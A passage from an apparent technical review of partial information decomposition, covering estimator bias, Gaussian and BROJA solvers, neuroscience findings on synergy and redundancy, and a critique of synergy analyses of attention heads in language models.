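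Measuring usable information departs further from ordinary information than adding noise or quantizing does. Processing can create usable information, though not ordinary information, because a later layer may rearrange what an earlier one held into a form that a linear predictor can read. Synergy also depends on the predictor. Given both inputs of an exclusive-or, a linear predictor cannot predict the output better than chance, while a small neural network can recover the whole bit. This dependence is acceptable if the question is what the next layer can use, but then the predictor family V should resemble that layer.

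### Too few samples

The simplest estimator, the plug-in estimator, replaces the probabilities in the formula with observed frequencies. On average, it overestimates mutual information. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) shows why by simulating a system that carries no information about the stimulus. In a small sample, the responses to different stimuli differ slightly by chance. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the resulting errors do not cancel out across experiments.

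If X has K_X possible values, Y has K_Y, and there are N independent samples, the leading term of the bias is

(K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

PID is especially vulnerable because the joint term has many more possible values than the single-source terms. Suppose two neurons have eight activation levels each, the target has ten values, and there are 1,000 samples. The pair has 64 possible states, so the biases are

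- each neuron alone: 7 × 9 / (2,000 ln 2) = 0.045 bits
- both neurons together: 63 × 9 / (2,000 ln 2) = 0.409 bits

Synergy minus redundancy equals the joint term minus the two single-neuron terms, so sampling alone adds about 0.32 bits to the difference. If the neurons are unrelated to the target, a measure without negative atoms will on average give between 0.32 and 0.36 bits of false synergy. Reducing the net bias to 0.01 bits would take about 32,000 samples.

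The bias also differs between pairs. If each neuron in a pair uses only two levels, the bias with the same 1,000 samples is about 0.006 bits instead of 0.32. A search for the most synergistic pairs would therefore tend to pick neurons that use many levels, even if none of them encoded anything jointly.

The usual check for bias is to shuffle the target values across samples and repeat the analysis. Shuffling keeps the relationship between the neurons but breaks their link with the target, so any information that remains is bias. A researcher can subtract the average over many shuffles from the original estimate. This works best when the true information is small, since the bias may be different when the neurons predict the target.

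Neuroscientists have long corrected mutual information estimates for limited sampling, but corrections for PID are more recent. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023), Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had studied the bias and variance of PID estimates. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) has since provided corrections for both kinds of data. A conference abstract from the same group, *A Toolbox for Robust Estimates of Multivariate Information from Neural Data*, still describes the effect of limited sampling on PID as under-explored.

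Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the problem in their digit experiments by treating the training images as the entire population. This makes their values exact for those images, but the values do not extend to new ones. They acknowledge that the test images are only a sample and that bias could affect the test results. Since the bias favours synergy, it could account for some of the higher complexity they found on test images.

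### Too many atoms

An atom is defined by which groups of units provide it. If one group provides a piece of information, every larger group that contains it does too, and the full set always does. For two units, this leaves two free choices, whether the first unit provides it alone and whether the second does, so there are four atoms. With more units, the number of consistent answers grows extremely fast:

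| Units | Groups, each with its own mutual information | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Ehrlich and colleagues attribute this growth to the many ways several variables can encode information, not to a defect in PID. The growth still limits a full decomposition to about five units. Even without that limit, there would soon be too little data to add more units, because five neurons with eight levels each already have 32,768 joint states.

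One shortcut is to analyse a random subset of a layer's neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on a layer of ten neurons, drawing five at a time. Representational complexity, the average number of neurons needed to obtain a piece of information, fell during training, as it had in the smaller layers, but varied a lot between subsets.

The more serious problem is that the subset's value does not bound the layer's value in either direction. Suppose the class is the exclusive-or of neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 3 is a copy of the class. The layer has a complexity of 1, since neuron 3 is enough, but the subset of neurons 1 and 2 has a complexity of 2. If the class is instead the parity of three neurons, any two of them carry no information about it, so the pair's complexity is undefined.

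Merging neurons works better in theory. If a researcher combines every d neurons into one group and treats the groups as the sources, the complexity of the layer satisfies

C_groups ≤ C ≤ d × C_groups.

If a piece of information requires at least m neurons, those m neurons belong to at most m groups, so it requires at most m groups. Each group contains only d neurons, so it also requires at least m/d groups. Averaging over all the atoms gives the bound. This last step is valid only if no atom is negative, which the shared-exclusions measure does not guarantee, so the proof does not fully cover the measure that Ehrlich and colleagues used.

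When Ehrlich and colleagues merged the ten neurons into five pairs, complexity again fell during training. With d = 2 neurons per group, a grouped value of 1.2 means that the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4. For a layer of 4,000 neurons in five groups, d is 800, and the same grouped value would allow anything from 1.2 to 960. They accept that the bound is too loose to be practical for large networks.

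Riedl and Rosas list other ways to avoid the full decomposition, such as computing only the atoms of interest or using reduced decompositions whose computation grows linearly with the number of sources. They also mention decomposing many small subsets and combining the results, which has the same weakness as other subset analyses.

### Solvers for BROJA

BROJA minimizes over every distribution that has the same relationship between each source and the target as the data. For discrete variables this problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum, and the answer is reliable if the probabilities are. The difficulty is the size of the probability table, which needs 640 entries for two neurons with eight levels each and a target with ten values, but about 11 billion for two groups of five such neurons.

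*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) describes BATCH, an alternative for continuous, high-dimensional sources. BATCH uses a neural network to represent the distribution and trains it on small batches of data to minimize the information while keeping the source–target relationships fixed. It requires a target with a finite number of values, and separate data for training the network and for computing the atoms.

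Xiu and colleagues applied BATCH to 26 models with up to 90 billion parameters. The sources were the averaged image and text embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs), and the target was the model's choice among two to four answers. They trained the estimator on between 1,500 and 3,246 examples per dataset and computed the atoms on a third as many. The method runs at this scale, but that does not show its estimates are accurate. If the optimization stops short of the true minimum, the method overstates unique information and understates redundancy and synergy.

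### Gaussian PID

If the variables are Gaussian, their covariances determine all the information, so no table is needed. BROJA equals MMI when the target is a single number. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) gives an exact formula for targets made up of several numbers.

Let Γ_X be the covariance that remains in the target once source X is known, and Γ_Y the covariance that remains once source Y is known. Solving

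Γ_Y v = λ Γ_X v

gives a set of target directions v, each with a ratio λ. A λ of 4 means that Y leaves four times as much variance in that direction as X does. The unique information is

U_X = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λ) and U_Y = ½ Σ max(0, −log₂ λ).

So in each direction, the source that leaves less uncertainty gets the difference as unique information.

For example, suppose the target is two independent numbers. X leaves a quarter of the first number's variance and half of the second's unexplained, while Y leaves half of the first's and a third of the second's. The ratios of Y's unexplained variance to X's are 2 and 2/3, so X has 0.5 bits of unique information and Y has 0.29, with 1 bit of redundancy. MMI would give 1.29 bits of redundancy and no unique information for Y, because it compares only the total information X and Y each have about the target.

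Sheelo and colleagues checked their formula against two earlier methods that search for the minimum step by step, one of them by Venkatesh and colleagues. On a standard test with a two-number target, the results agreed to within 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. With about 1,000 numbers in the target and in each source, the formula was up to a thousand times faster.

A harder test used brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 9,000 photographs. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex and the target was a later visual area, with between 2,813 and 3,704 measurements per photograph in total. Without correction, the sources appeared to carry 242 bits about the later area in the left hemisphere, including 73 bits of synergy. After shuffling, they still appeared to carry 127 bits, so more than half of the original estimate was an artefact of sampling.

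Sheelo and colleagues then applied the correction by Lorenz and colleagues, which subtracts a known bias from each mutual information. No exact bias formula is available for the total without synergy, so the correction averages two estimates of that bias, one from 20 shuffles and one from 20 artificial datasets drawn from the fitted Gaussian. The joint information fell to 115 bits and the synergy to 24 bits. In the shuffled data, the corrected atoms averaged about 1 bit in size. When the correction for the total without synergy used only shuffles, they averaged no more than 0.11 bits.

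All 656 decompositions in the analysis took 14.5 minutes on a workstation, while the faster of the two earlier methods was projected to take 21 days. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, but Sheelo and colleagues note that drawing conclusions about the brain would still require checking how far the data depart from a Gaussian distribution and validating the correction at this size.

In Gaussian PID, the formula for unique information requires only that each source be jointly Gaussian with the target, whereas the formula for synergy requires all three variables to be jointly Gaussian. Three variables can be pairwise jointly Gaussian and still have an exclusive-or relationship among their signs, which Gaussian PID would miss, as would Clauw and colleagues' estimator. Gaussian PID can detect synergy only when one source helps cancel the noise in another. Venkatesh and colleagues report that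 their estimator agreed closely with known answers even on some non-Gaussian distributions, but this cannot hold for a dependence that does not affect the covariances.

In a deterministic network, a Gaussian fit treats as noise everything that a linear predictor cannot explain. The resulting estimate is finite, but it measures roughly the information that a linear observer could use.

### Gaussian estimates for many sources

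*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) extends Gaussian estimates to more than two sources by defining the atoms differently. The definition uses hypothetical copies of the sources, each with the same relationship to the target as the original, but independent of one another given the target. Total synergy is how much more information the real sources together provide about the target than the copies do. Using copies of pairs, triples and larger groups separates the synergy by group size.

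They tested this on five artificial sources. Two of them contained the same noise with opposite signs, so adding them cancelled it. The noise in the other three cancelled only when all three were added. From 1,000 samples, the estimator identified both the pair and the triple, at about 4.5 and 4.1 bits. It also assigned 0.5 bits to groups of four and −1.3 bits to groups of five, although the example contained no such interactions. The exact covariances gave nearly the same values for these larger groups, so sampling error does not explain them.

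Computing total synergy and the unique information of one source relative to all the others took less than a second for 300 sources. Sorting synergy by group size exceeded the 1,000-second limit at 15 sources, and methods that first binned the data exceeded it at 4 to 15 sources.

### Activations that are not Gaussian

To handle other distributions, Sheelo and colleagues train normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks, to transform each variable so that the source–target pairs are approximately Gaussian. Inverting or recoding each variable this way changes neither the mutual information nor BROJA's atoms, so the researcher can decompose the transformed variables. The method still assumes that training has made the pairs approximately Gaussian. Transforming each variable separately can make each one Gaussian without making a source and the target jointly Gaussian.

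In *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024) estimate the shared-exclusions measure of redundancy without assuming a shape for the distribution. For discrete variables, the measure uses the probability that at least one of the two sources has its observed value. For continuous variables that probability is zero, so they replace it with the sum of the two probability densities, f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂). They estimate the redundancy from the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbours, which are short where samples are common and long where they are rare. They demonstrate the estimator on data from a simulated energy management system.

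The sum of densities depends on the units of measurement. If one source's values all become ten times larger, its density becomes ten times smaller, and it counts for less in the redundancy. This is a problem for ReLU networks, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The researcher therefore has to put the activations on a common scale first. One option in the 2024 work in effect replaces each value with its rank, which removes the dependence on units.

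ReLU activations are not fully continuous either, since they are exactly zero on many inputs. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (2024) notes that most PID measures work only for discrete variables, and that most of the continuous ones rely on specific assumptions. Few of these measures suit a neuron that outputs zero on half its inputs and a continuous range of values on the rest.

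### A layer with thousands of neurons

A full decomposition of a language-model layer with 4,096 neurons cannot be computed, even with better hardware. Comparing each neuron with the rest of the layer as a group is possible because it involves only two sources and four atoms. Under Gaussian BROJA, a neuron has unique information only if it predicts some direction of the target better than the other 4,095 neurons together.

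The choice of target matters here. The output of an MLP block is an exact weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so the covariance that remains once they are all known is zero and the information is infinite. A later layer avoids this, since other computations intervene. If the target also has 4,096 numbers, the covariance estimates require at least 8,192 samples to work at all, and many more to be accurate. For Gaussian variables, the leading bias of the joint information is

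(source dimensions × target dimensions) / (2N ln 2) bits.

This gives about 105 bits for the brain scans, below the 127 bits in the shuffled data, and 12 bits for the language-model layer with a million samples. Collecting a million tokens is easy, but neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, because Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare, extreme activations.

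Total synergy, as Lyu and colleagues define it, is also feasible to compute. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of sources, so a calculation that takes one second with 300 sources would take about 40 minutes with 4,096. The result is a single number for the whole layer, which doesn't show which neurons are responsible for the synergy.

The remaining option is to decompose pairs. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and a simple measure such as MMI takes little computation for each. If no pair were synergistic, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would still flag about 8,400, so the threshold has to be much stricter. Decomposing pairs also misses any code that requires three or more neurons. A pair that looks synergistic may hold information that a third neuron provides by itself, which a researcher can check by searching the layer for a single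 neuron that predicts the same part of the target.

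## What the decomposition has shown in neuroscience

Neuroscientists asked whether neurons duplicate or complement one another long before PID existed, and they have since applied PID to recordings from living cells. Living neurons are noisy, unlike the units of most artificial networks, so the same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time. This noise keeps the information between stimulus and response finite, so researchers don't have to add noise themselves.

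### Synergy minus redundancy in the retina

Early studies could measure only the difference between synergy and redundancy, or net synergy. For two neurons X₁ and X₂ and a stimulus Y, it is

S − R = I(X₁;X₂|Y) − I(X₁;X₂).

The first term is the dependence between the neurons when the stimulus is fixed, which neuroscientists call noise correlation. The second is their overall dependence. Net synergy can be positive only when there is noise correlation, so it is never positive in a network without randomness when the target is the whole input.

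*Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues, 2005) measured this difference in ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. The team recorded from four salamander retinas while showing 12 natural movies. The sources were the spike trains of two cells, and the target was the movie itself, so nobody had to label what it showed. They divided net redundancy by the smaller of the two cells' mutual informations with the movie, which gives 1 when one cell's information is all contained in the other's.

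Across 1,838 pairs of retinal cells, redundancy reached about 50% for some neighbours, but most pairs were nearly independent, and net synergy stayed below 5%. Even so, Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell is noticeably redundant with 114 others within half a millimetre, and that these small overlaps together repeat its information about 11 times. Flickering checkerboards, which lack the correlations of natural scenes, gave almost the same figure (10.8), so most of the duplication seems to come from the retina's own circuitry.

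Net synergy is co-information with the sign reversed, so equal amounts of synergy and redundancy cancel out. Even a clearly synergistic pair of cells can have some redundancy. Suppose two stimuli are equally common. Exactly one of the two cells, chosen at random, fires for the first stimulus, and neither fires for the second. Each cell alone carries 0.31 bits about the stimulus, and together they carry 1 bit, so net synergy is 0.38 bits. I_min, MMI and BROJA all split the 1 bit into 0.69 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits of redundancy.

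### A cell's own next activity as the target

Neurons cultured in a dish receive no stimulus, so researchers use a cell's next activity as the target. This is the converging arrangement, which needs no labels.

Wibral, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition*, analysed existing recordings of a single culture of about 50,000 rat cortical neurons, made on five days between day 7 and day 34. They used 16 electrodes, which gave 240 ordered pairs. Each electrode probably picked up one or two neurons, so the units were small clusters, not single cells. For each pair, the target was whether unit A fired in the next 8 milliseconds, and the sources were the recent pasts of A and of another unit, B. With BROJA as the measure, the atoms have a natural reading:

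- Information unique to A's past is information that A has stored.
- Information unique to B's past has passed from B to A unchanged.
- Redundant information is present in both pasts.
- Synergistic information depends on both B's signal and A's own state. Wibral and colleagues call this information modification and treat it as a measure of computation.

In the first two recordings, most of the information was unique to a unit's own past, as expected of neurons with few connections. Synergy and redundancy dominated in the middle of the period. Redundancy dominated after that, and synergy's share fell in the last recording. From first to last, the five recordings contained 0, 0, 7, 50 and 73 bursts that spread across the whole system.

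Wibral and colleagues argue that the decomposition alone would have been enough to infer the culture's development. That is encouraging for a method that uses no labels, although the burst counts already show much of the same development. The amounts of information were also tiny. In the first two recordings, nearly every pair had less than a thousandth of a bit, and the standard bias formula gives a sampling error of up to about 0.0002 bits for a 30-minute recording. However, this error would mostly appear as synergy, so it can't explain why stored information dominated early on.

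The late fall in synergy doesn't mean the neurons had lost the ability to combine signals. Wibral and colleagues stress that the atoms depend on the inputs as well as on what a neuron does with them. Their example is an AND gate, which is active only when both inputs are. With independent, evenly balanced inputs, BROJA gives 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits of redundancy. If the inputs agree three-quarters of the time, the same gate has 0.41 bits of synergy and 0.55 bits of redundancy. In the culture, bursts made the units' activity more alike, which would have a similar effect.

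Timme and Lapish simulated a circuit in which two stimuli drive neurons that inhibit a third neuron. With background excitation, the third neuron's firing shows both synergy and redundancy between the stimuli. Without it, every term in the decomposition is near zero, because the neuron has too little activity for the inhibition to suppress. The result depends on the neuron's background input, and a decomposition of an artificial unit would likewise depend on the dataset used.

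### Synergy downstream of connected cells

Sherrill, Timme and colleagues (2021), in *Partial information decomposition reveals that synergistic neural integration is greater downstream*, had far more data and could separate individual cells. They made hour-long recordings of 25 cultures of mouse cortex, each with 98 to 594 neurons. They first identified connections using transfer entropy, which measures how much one cell's past helps predict another cell's next activity beyond what the second cell's own past predicts. They then analyzed every group of three cells in which two senders connected to the same receiver. The sources were the two senders' pasts, the target was the receiver's next activity given its own past, and the redundancy measure was I_min.

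Synergy was higher when the senders were also connected to each other. It averaged 0.8% of the receiver's entropy with no connection between the senders, 1.2% with a connection in one direction and 1.4% with connections in both. Groups with more connections between the senders than from the receiver back to them made up 14% of all groups but accounted for 20% of the synergy. The pattern held after Sherrill and colleagues allowed for the mutual information between the senders and, in a separate analysis, for the strength of their connections to the receiver. Connections from the receiver back to the senders were associated with less synergy as a share of the receiver's entropy but more synergy in bits.

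The main result also appeared with BROJA, another version of PID. It did not appear in net synergy, an older measure, because redundancy rose along with synergy. Sherrill and colleagues take this as evidence that PID can detect something net synergy misses, and they expect other versions of PID to agree.

That expectation is too optimistic. When redundancy and synergy rise together and their difference stays the same, the increase is in the overlap, the only quantity on which non-negative measures differ. A measure with zero overlap would probably show little or no increase in synergy. I_min and BROJA are not very independent checks, since both base redundancy only on how each sender relates to the receiver. A measure that also depends on how the senders relate to each other would be a harder test.

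Synergy between a unit's inputs is weak evidence that the unit does anything more elaborate than apply a threshold to a sum, which an ordinary ReLU neuron also does. *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* argues that synergy in recordings shows that neurons don't just add up their inputs and fire in response to the total. But an AND gate does exactly that, firing when the total reaches two, and with independent, balanced inputs it has at least 0.19 bits of synergy under every non-negative measure.

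### Grid cells and codes with a known structure

Recordings alone can't show which redundancy measure is right, because nobody knows the true atoms. In *Information-theoretic tools to understand distributed source coding in neuroscience*, Feldman, Venkatesh and colleagues therefore started with simulated grid cells whose code they had designed. Grid cells fire at many regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The cells were the sources, and the animal's location was the target.

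Feldman and colleagues divided a square enclosure into 100 smaller squares and decided at random whether each cell would fire in each square. Two such cells are independent, and each carries about 1 bit about the location. The measures therefore disagree as they do on the two-bit copy, with I_min giving 1 bit of redundancy and BROJA giving none. Feldman and colleagues prefer BROJA because independent cells should share no information.

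They then built a group of seven cells from a Hamming code, an error-correcting code. Four cells were random, and combinations of those four determined the other three. They measured how much unique information one cell keeps as the comparison group grows. In an ideal version of this code, the average is 0.8 bits against three other cells and 0.2 bits against four. BROJA showed this sharp fall and, as it should, a more gradual one for a less efficient code.

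This is a useful but limited check of BROJA. The comparison included only two measures, and they differed on the two-bit copy, where BROJA was designed to give zero redundancy. BROJA also gives odd results. Suppose one cell fires when the animal is in the left half of the enclosure and another fires when it is in the top half. BROJA gives zero redundancy about which quarter the animal is in, but 0.31 bits about whether it is in the top-left quarter (an AND gate), even though knowing the quarter would settle that question. Liardi and colleagues recount that Bertschinger and colleagues criticised I_min because its redundancy can also fall when the target is more detailed.

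Feldman and colleagues also proved that if the location fully determines whether each cell fires, BROJA's synergy about the location is zero, and the unique information of one cell relative to another is H(X₁|X₂), the entropy left in the first cell once the second is known. This is because fixing how each cell depends on the location leaves only one possible joint distribution. The same proof covers any two units in an artificial network without randomness, with the whole input as the target, so the BROJA decomposition adds nothing to what ordinary entropies show in that case.

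The real data came from an earlier experiment with rats exploring an enclosure one metre across. Feldman and colleagues used only BROJA to analyse five cells from each of five rats, treating a cell as active wherever it fired at least once per second. When the target was which of 1,600 small squares the rat was in, a cell had mostly unique information relative to one other cell, and its unique information fell steadily as they added more cells. When the target was only whether the rat was in the left or right half, all the atoms were small and synergy was the largest. They had expected both results and do not present them as discoveries about the brain. Still, the same recordings switched from mostly unique to mostly synergistic information when the target changed, as the two-unit examples earlier would predict.

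### Features that one cell combines

The studies so far concern synergy between cells. To study feature mixing, researchers can instead examine how a single cell combines two properties of the world. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* does this with an animal's position and direction of movement. In both brain areas it covers, the information in firing rates is synergistic, meaning that the rate carries more information about position and direction together than the sum of what it carries about each.

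The sign of this result was certain in advance. For two features f₁ and f₂ and a cell's response T, net synergy is I(f₁;f₂|T) − I(f₁;f₂). The animals moved in both directions equally often at every position, so the second term was zero and net redundancy was impossible. Even a cell that simply adds or subtracts two independent features has positive net synergy. The neuron h = f₁ − f₂ from the first section, for example, has half a bit. The size of the synergy can be informative, but its presence shows only that the two features are dependent given the cell's response.

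Even this modest analysis is much harder to do in brains than in artificial networks. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* looks for neurons that combine a learned cue with the opening of a door. The study ran its PID on a trained recurrent network because the method needed many repeated trials and activity from the whole population, which the biological recordings could not provide.

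### Information that behaviour uses

A neuron can carry information about a stimulus that the animal ignores. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) uses PID to define intersection information, the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. For a stimulus S, a neural response R and a choice C,

I_II(S;R;C) = min{ SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C}) }.

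SI stands for shared, or redundant, information. The first term is the information about the choice shared by the stimulus and the response, and the second is the information about the stimulus shared by the response and the choice.

Neither term is enough alone. Suppose a neuron fires at random, independently of the stimulus, and the animal presses a lever only when the stimulus is present and the neuron fires. This is the AND gate again, so BROJA gives 0.31 bits of redundant information about the choice. But the neuron carries no information about the stimulus, so the second term is zero, which makes the intersection information zero. With a non-negative redundancy measure, intersection information cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* also requires that recording more features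 of the neural activity never reduce intersection information.

Intersection information is useful for comparing candidate codes, such as spike count and spike timing, but it can't prove that the animal uses a particular neuron's activity to make its choice. If two neurons carry identical information about the stimulus and only one influences the choice, both get the same score. An experimenter would have to silence each neuron to tell them apart. Silencing units is routine in artificial networks, and the model's answer could take the place of the animal's choice, but S would still have to be an input property chosen by a person or an algorithm.

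### ΦID and the synergistic core

Ordinary PID treats the future of two units as a single target. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) also splits that future into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, so it can follow information as it changes form. *May the 4C's be with you*, a review of methods for analysing brain scans, notes that information storage and transfer alone don't describe everything that can happen in a system.

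With two units, information can take four forms now and four forms later, which gives 16 atoms. For example:

| What happens between now and later | Change in form |
|---|---|
| The first unit's bit passes to both units | Unique to redundant |
| Two copies of a bit survive only in the second unit | Redundant to unique |
| Both units take new random values, but their exclusive-or stays the same | Synergistic to synergistic |

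Nine ordinary mutual informations each give one equation for these atoms. Applying a PID redundancy measure forwards and backwards in time gives six more, and defining what is redundant at both times gives the last. ΦID therefore depends on the choice of redundancy measure even more than PID does.

Luppi and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, applied ΦID to functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. The units were 232 brain regions, each containing a huge number of neurons, and the signal was blood oxygenation, which changes over seconds. For each pair of regions, they measured the synergy that stayed synergistic and the redundancy that stayed redundant. They then ranked the regions on each measure and took the difference between the two ranks. The regions that rank high on synergy relative to redundancy form the "synergistic core". *Neural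 interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* says that work of this kind links synergy to complex cognition in higher-order brain networks, and redundancy to more specialised processing between physically connected regions.

The ranks are relative, so a region in the core may have more redundancy than synergy in bits, as long as other regions have even more redundancy. The ranks also don't show what a region's activity represents.

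The choice of measure is a more serious problem. Luppi and colleagues used MMI, reasoning that most measures agree for Gaussian variables, but that holds only when the target is a single number, and here the target is the joint future of two regions. Suppose two unrelated units each keep their own random bit over time. Liardi and colleagues use a similar pair of time series to explain why many people expect no redundancy in such a case. MMI instead treats the pair as a two-bit copy. Using MMI for all the redundancy terms in ΦID gives 2 bits of synergy that stays synergistic, offset by negative values elsewhere. Two regions with slow, unrelated signals could therefore look synergistic simply because each predicts its own future.

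This means the ranking needs a control for how slowly each region's signal changes. The core isn't necessarily an artefact, since real regions are not independent and the ranking also takes redundancy into account. The same concern applies to Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' parallel claim about language models.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Sherrill and colleagues provide the best example of checking results from real cells with a second measure, though the two measures are closely related. *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* describes another study that used two measures, in which Kay and colleagues analysed a visual contrast-detection task. They showed that a signal can change how well a neuron passes on its main input without being passed on itself. *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions* extends such comparisons to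 real and simulated pyramidal cells. The retina study had no redundancy measure to vary, and the studies of rat cultures and real grid cells each used only BROJA.

Evidence from interventions is scarcer. *The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics* measures synergy in cortical cultures given a psychedelic drug, but the drug affects the whole culture, so the results can't show whether the synergistic cells matter more than others. Neither culture study nor the grid-cell study silenced the cells it had identified from the atoms. Proca and colleagues have done that experiment in small artificial networks.

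Without an intervention, the atoms also don't identify the mechanism that produced them. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* applies the decomposition to all pairs of neurons in two sets of calcium-imaging recordings, which track activity through changes in fluorescence. It notes that two neurons can be redundant because both respond to the same outside variable or because they excite each other, and that synergy can come from different responses to that variable or from mutual inhibition.

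None of these studies used PID to discover what an unfamiliar cell encodes. When a result involves position, direction or a stimulus, the researchers had chosen that variable beforehand. The studies that used only neural activity, in cultures and in resting brains, describe how units share information and how this changes with development or wiring. Applying the same analysis to an unlabelled network might give a similar description, but finding out what the information is about would still require another method.

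## What the decomposition has shown in language and vision-language models

Language models have far too many units for a full decomposition, so the 2026 studies decompose pairs of large components or treat whole inputs, texts or layers as the sources. One study looks for a synergistic core like the one Luppi and colleagues described in the human brain.

### Synergy in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated each attention head as the counterpart of a brain region. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 60 short prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting a sentence to inventing a sport for Mars. As each model generated a 100-token answer, they recorded the size (L2 norm) of every head's output vector at each token. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they used experts as the units instead of attention heads.

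Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then ranked the heads as Luppi and colleagues had ranked brain regions. They applied ΦID to every pair of heads, from one token to the next, and averaged each head's persistent synergy and persistent redundancy over its pairs. They ranked the heads on each average, and the difference between a head's two ranks shows how synergistic it is relative to the others. In all the model families, the middle layers were the most synergistic by this measure, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. To test whether the transformer architecture alone produces this pattern, they repeated the analysis on versions of Pythia-1B saved at different points in training. The pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually.

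They also treated the pairwise values as the connections of a network. The synergy network had shorter routes between heads, while the redundancy network divided more clearly into clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

These results don't show how large the differences between layers are. Ranks leave out the number of bits, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each model's layer averages to run from 0 to 1, so some layer always scores 1 even if the layers hardly differ.

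### Silencing and training the synergistic heads

Unlike most of the neuroscience work, the study includes interventions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues silenced more and more heads, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and damaged models. Both models read the same preceding text, so early errors could not accumulate. In all four models tested, silencing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than silencing heads in random order.

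They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, less when they added it to randomly chosen heads, and least when they added it to the most redundant heads.

The last experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, updating the synergistic half worked best. The effect size, Hedges' g, was about 1.4 compared with a random half and about 5.0 compared with the redundant half.

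Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here each group is a set of repeated training runs, whose results may vary little, so a g of 5 does not necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy. With five runs per condition, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for g of about 0 to 2.8 in the comparison with random heads. The experiment is stronger evidence that updating only the redundant heads works badly than that updating the synergistic heads works best.

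Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference under supervised training to memorisation, which supervised training tends to encourage and which could use any part of the network. This is possible, but the two kinds of training used different datasets, which could also explain the result.

### Synergy or position in the network

A random set of heads comes from every layer, while the synergistic set comes mostly from the middle, so comparing the two sets also compares middle layers with the rest of the network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite research suggesting that middle layers hold richer representations and are the best place to concentrate parameters. They also cite studies in which removing middle layers did little harm, so the importance of these layers was not certain in advance.

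Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to compare the most and least synergistic heads within the same layer. Their experiments show that ranking heads by synergy identifies important ones, but not that it works better than selecting heads by layer number.

Slow changes in each unit's activity are another possible explanation, as with the brain scans. Activity in middle-layer heads might change with the topic of an answer, while activity in first-layer heads changes with each new word. Training would produce that difference too, so the Pythia-1B result does not rule this explanation out. A researcher could test it by pairing one head's record from one answer with another head's record from a different answer. No interaction can link the two records, so any synergy between them must come from slow changes or sampling error. Riedl and Rosas recommend a related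 control, shuffling blocks of the time series, but the study of language models does not report it.

It is also unclear which redundancy measure produced the ranking. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define redundancy with I_min in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas say the same study used MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. The difference may not matter much, because both measures give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the two-bit copy, the case behind the persistence problem. A measure that gives zero for both would be a better test of the ranking.

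A measure with zero overlap could also rank the heads differently, because it would count only net synergy. Van Santen and colleagues show that MMI gives the most synergy of any non-negative measure for two sources. A head that predicts only its own future could therefore look synergistic with nearly every partner.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm discards the direction of a head's output and that they did not analyse MLP layers. The pattern also appears among experts, so it isn't limited to attention heads, but each expert is a small MLP with many neurons.

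The study's controls address the untrained architecture and the effect of damaging an arbitrary set of heads, but not layer position, persistence or the choice of measure. There do not appear to be any independent replications or published critiques yet.

### Image and text as the two sources

Xiu and colleagues used BROJA and the BATCH estimator to decompose the information that the image and text embeddings carry about a vision-language model's own answers to multiple-choice questions. They used the correct answers only to score accuracy.

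On two of the four benchmarks, the more accurate models also had more synergy:

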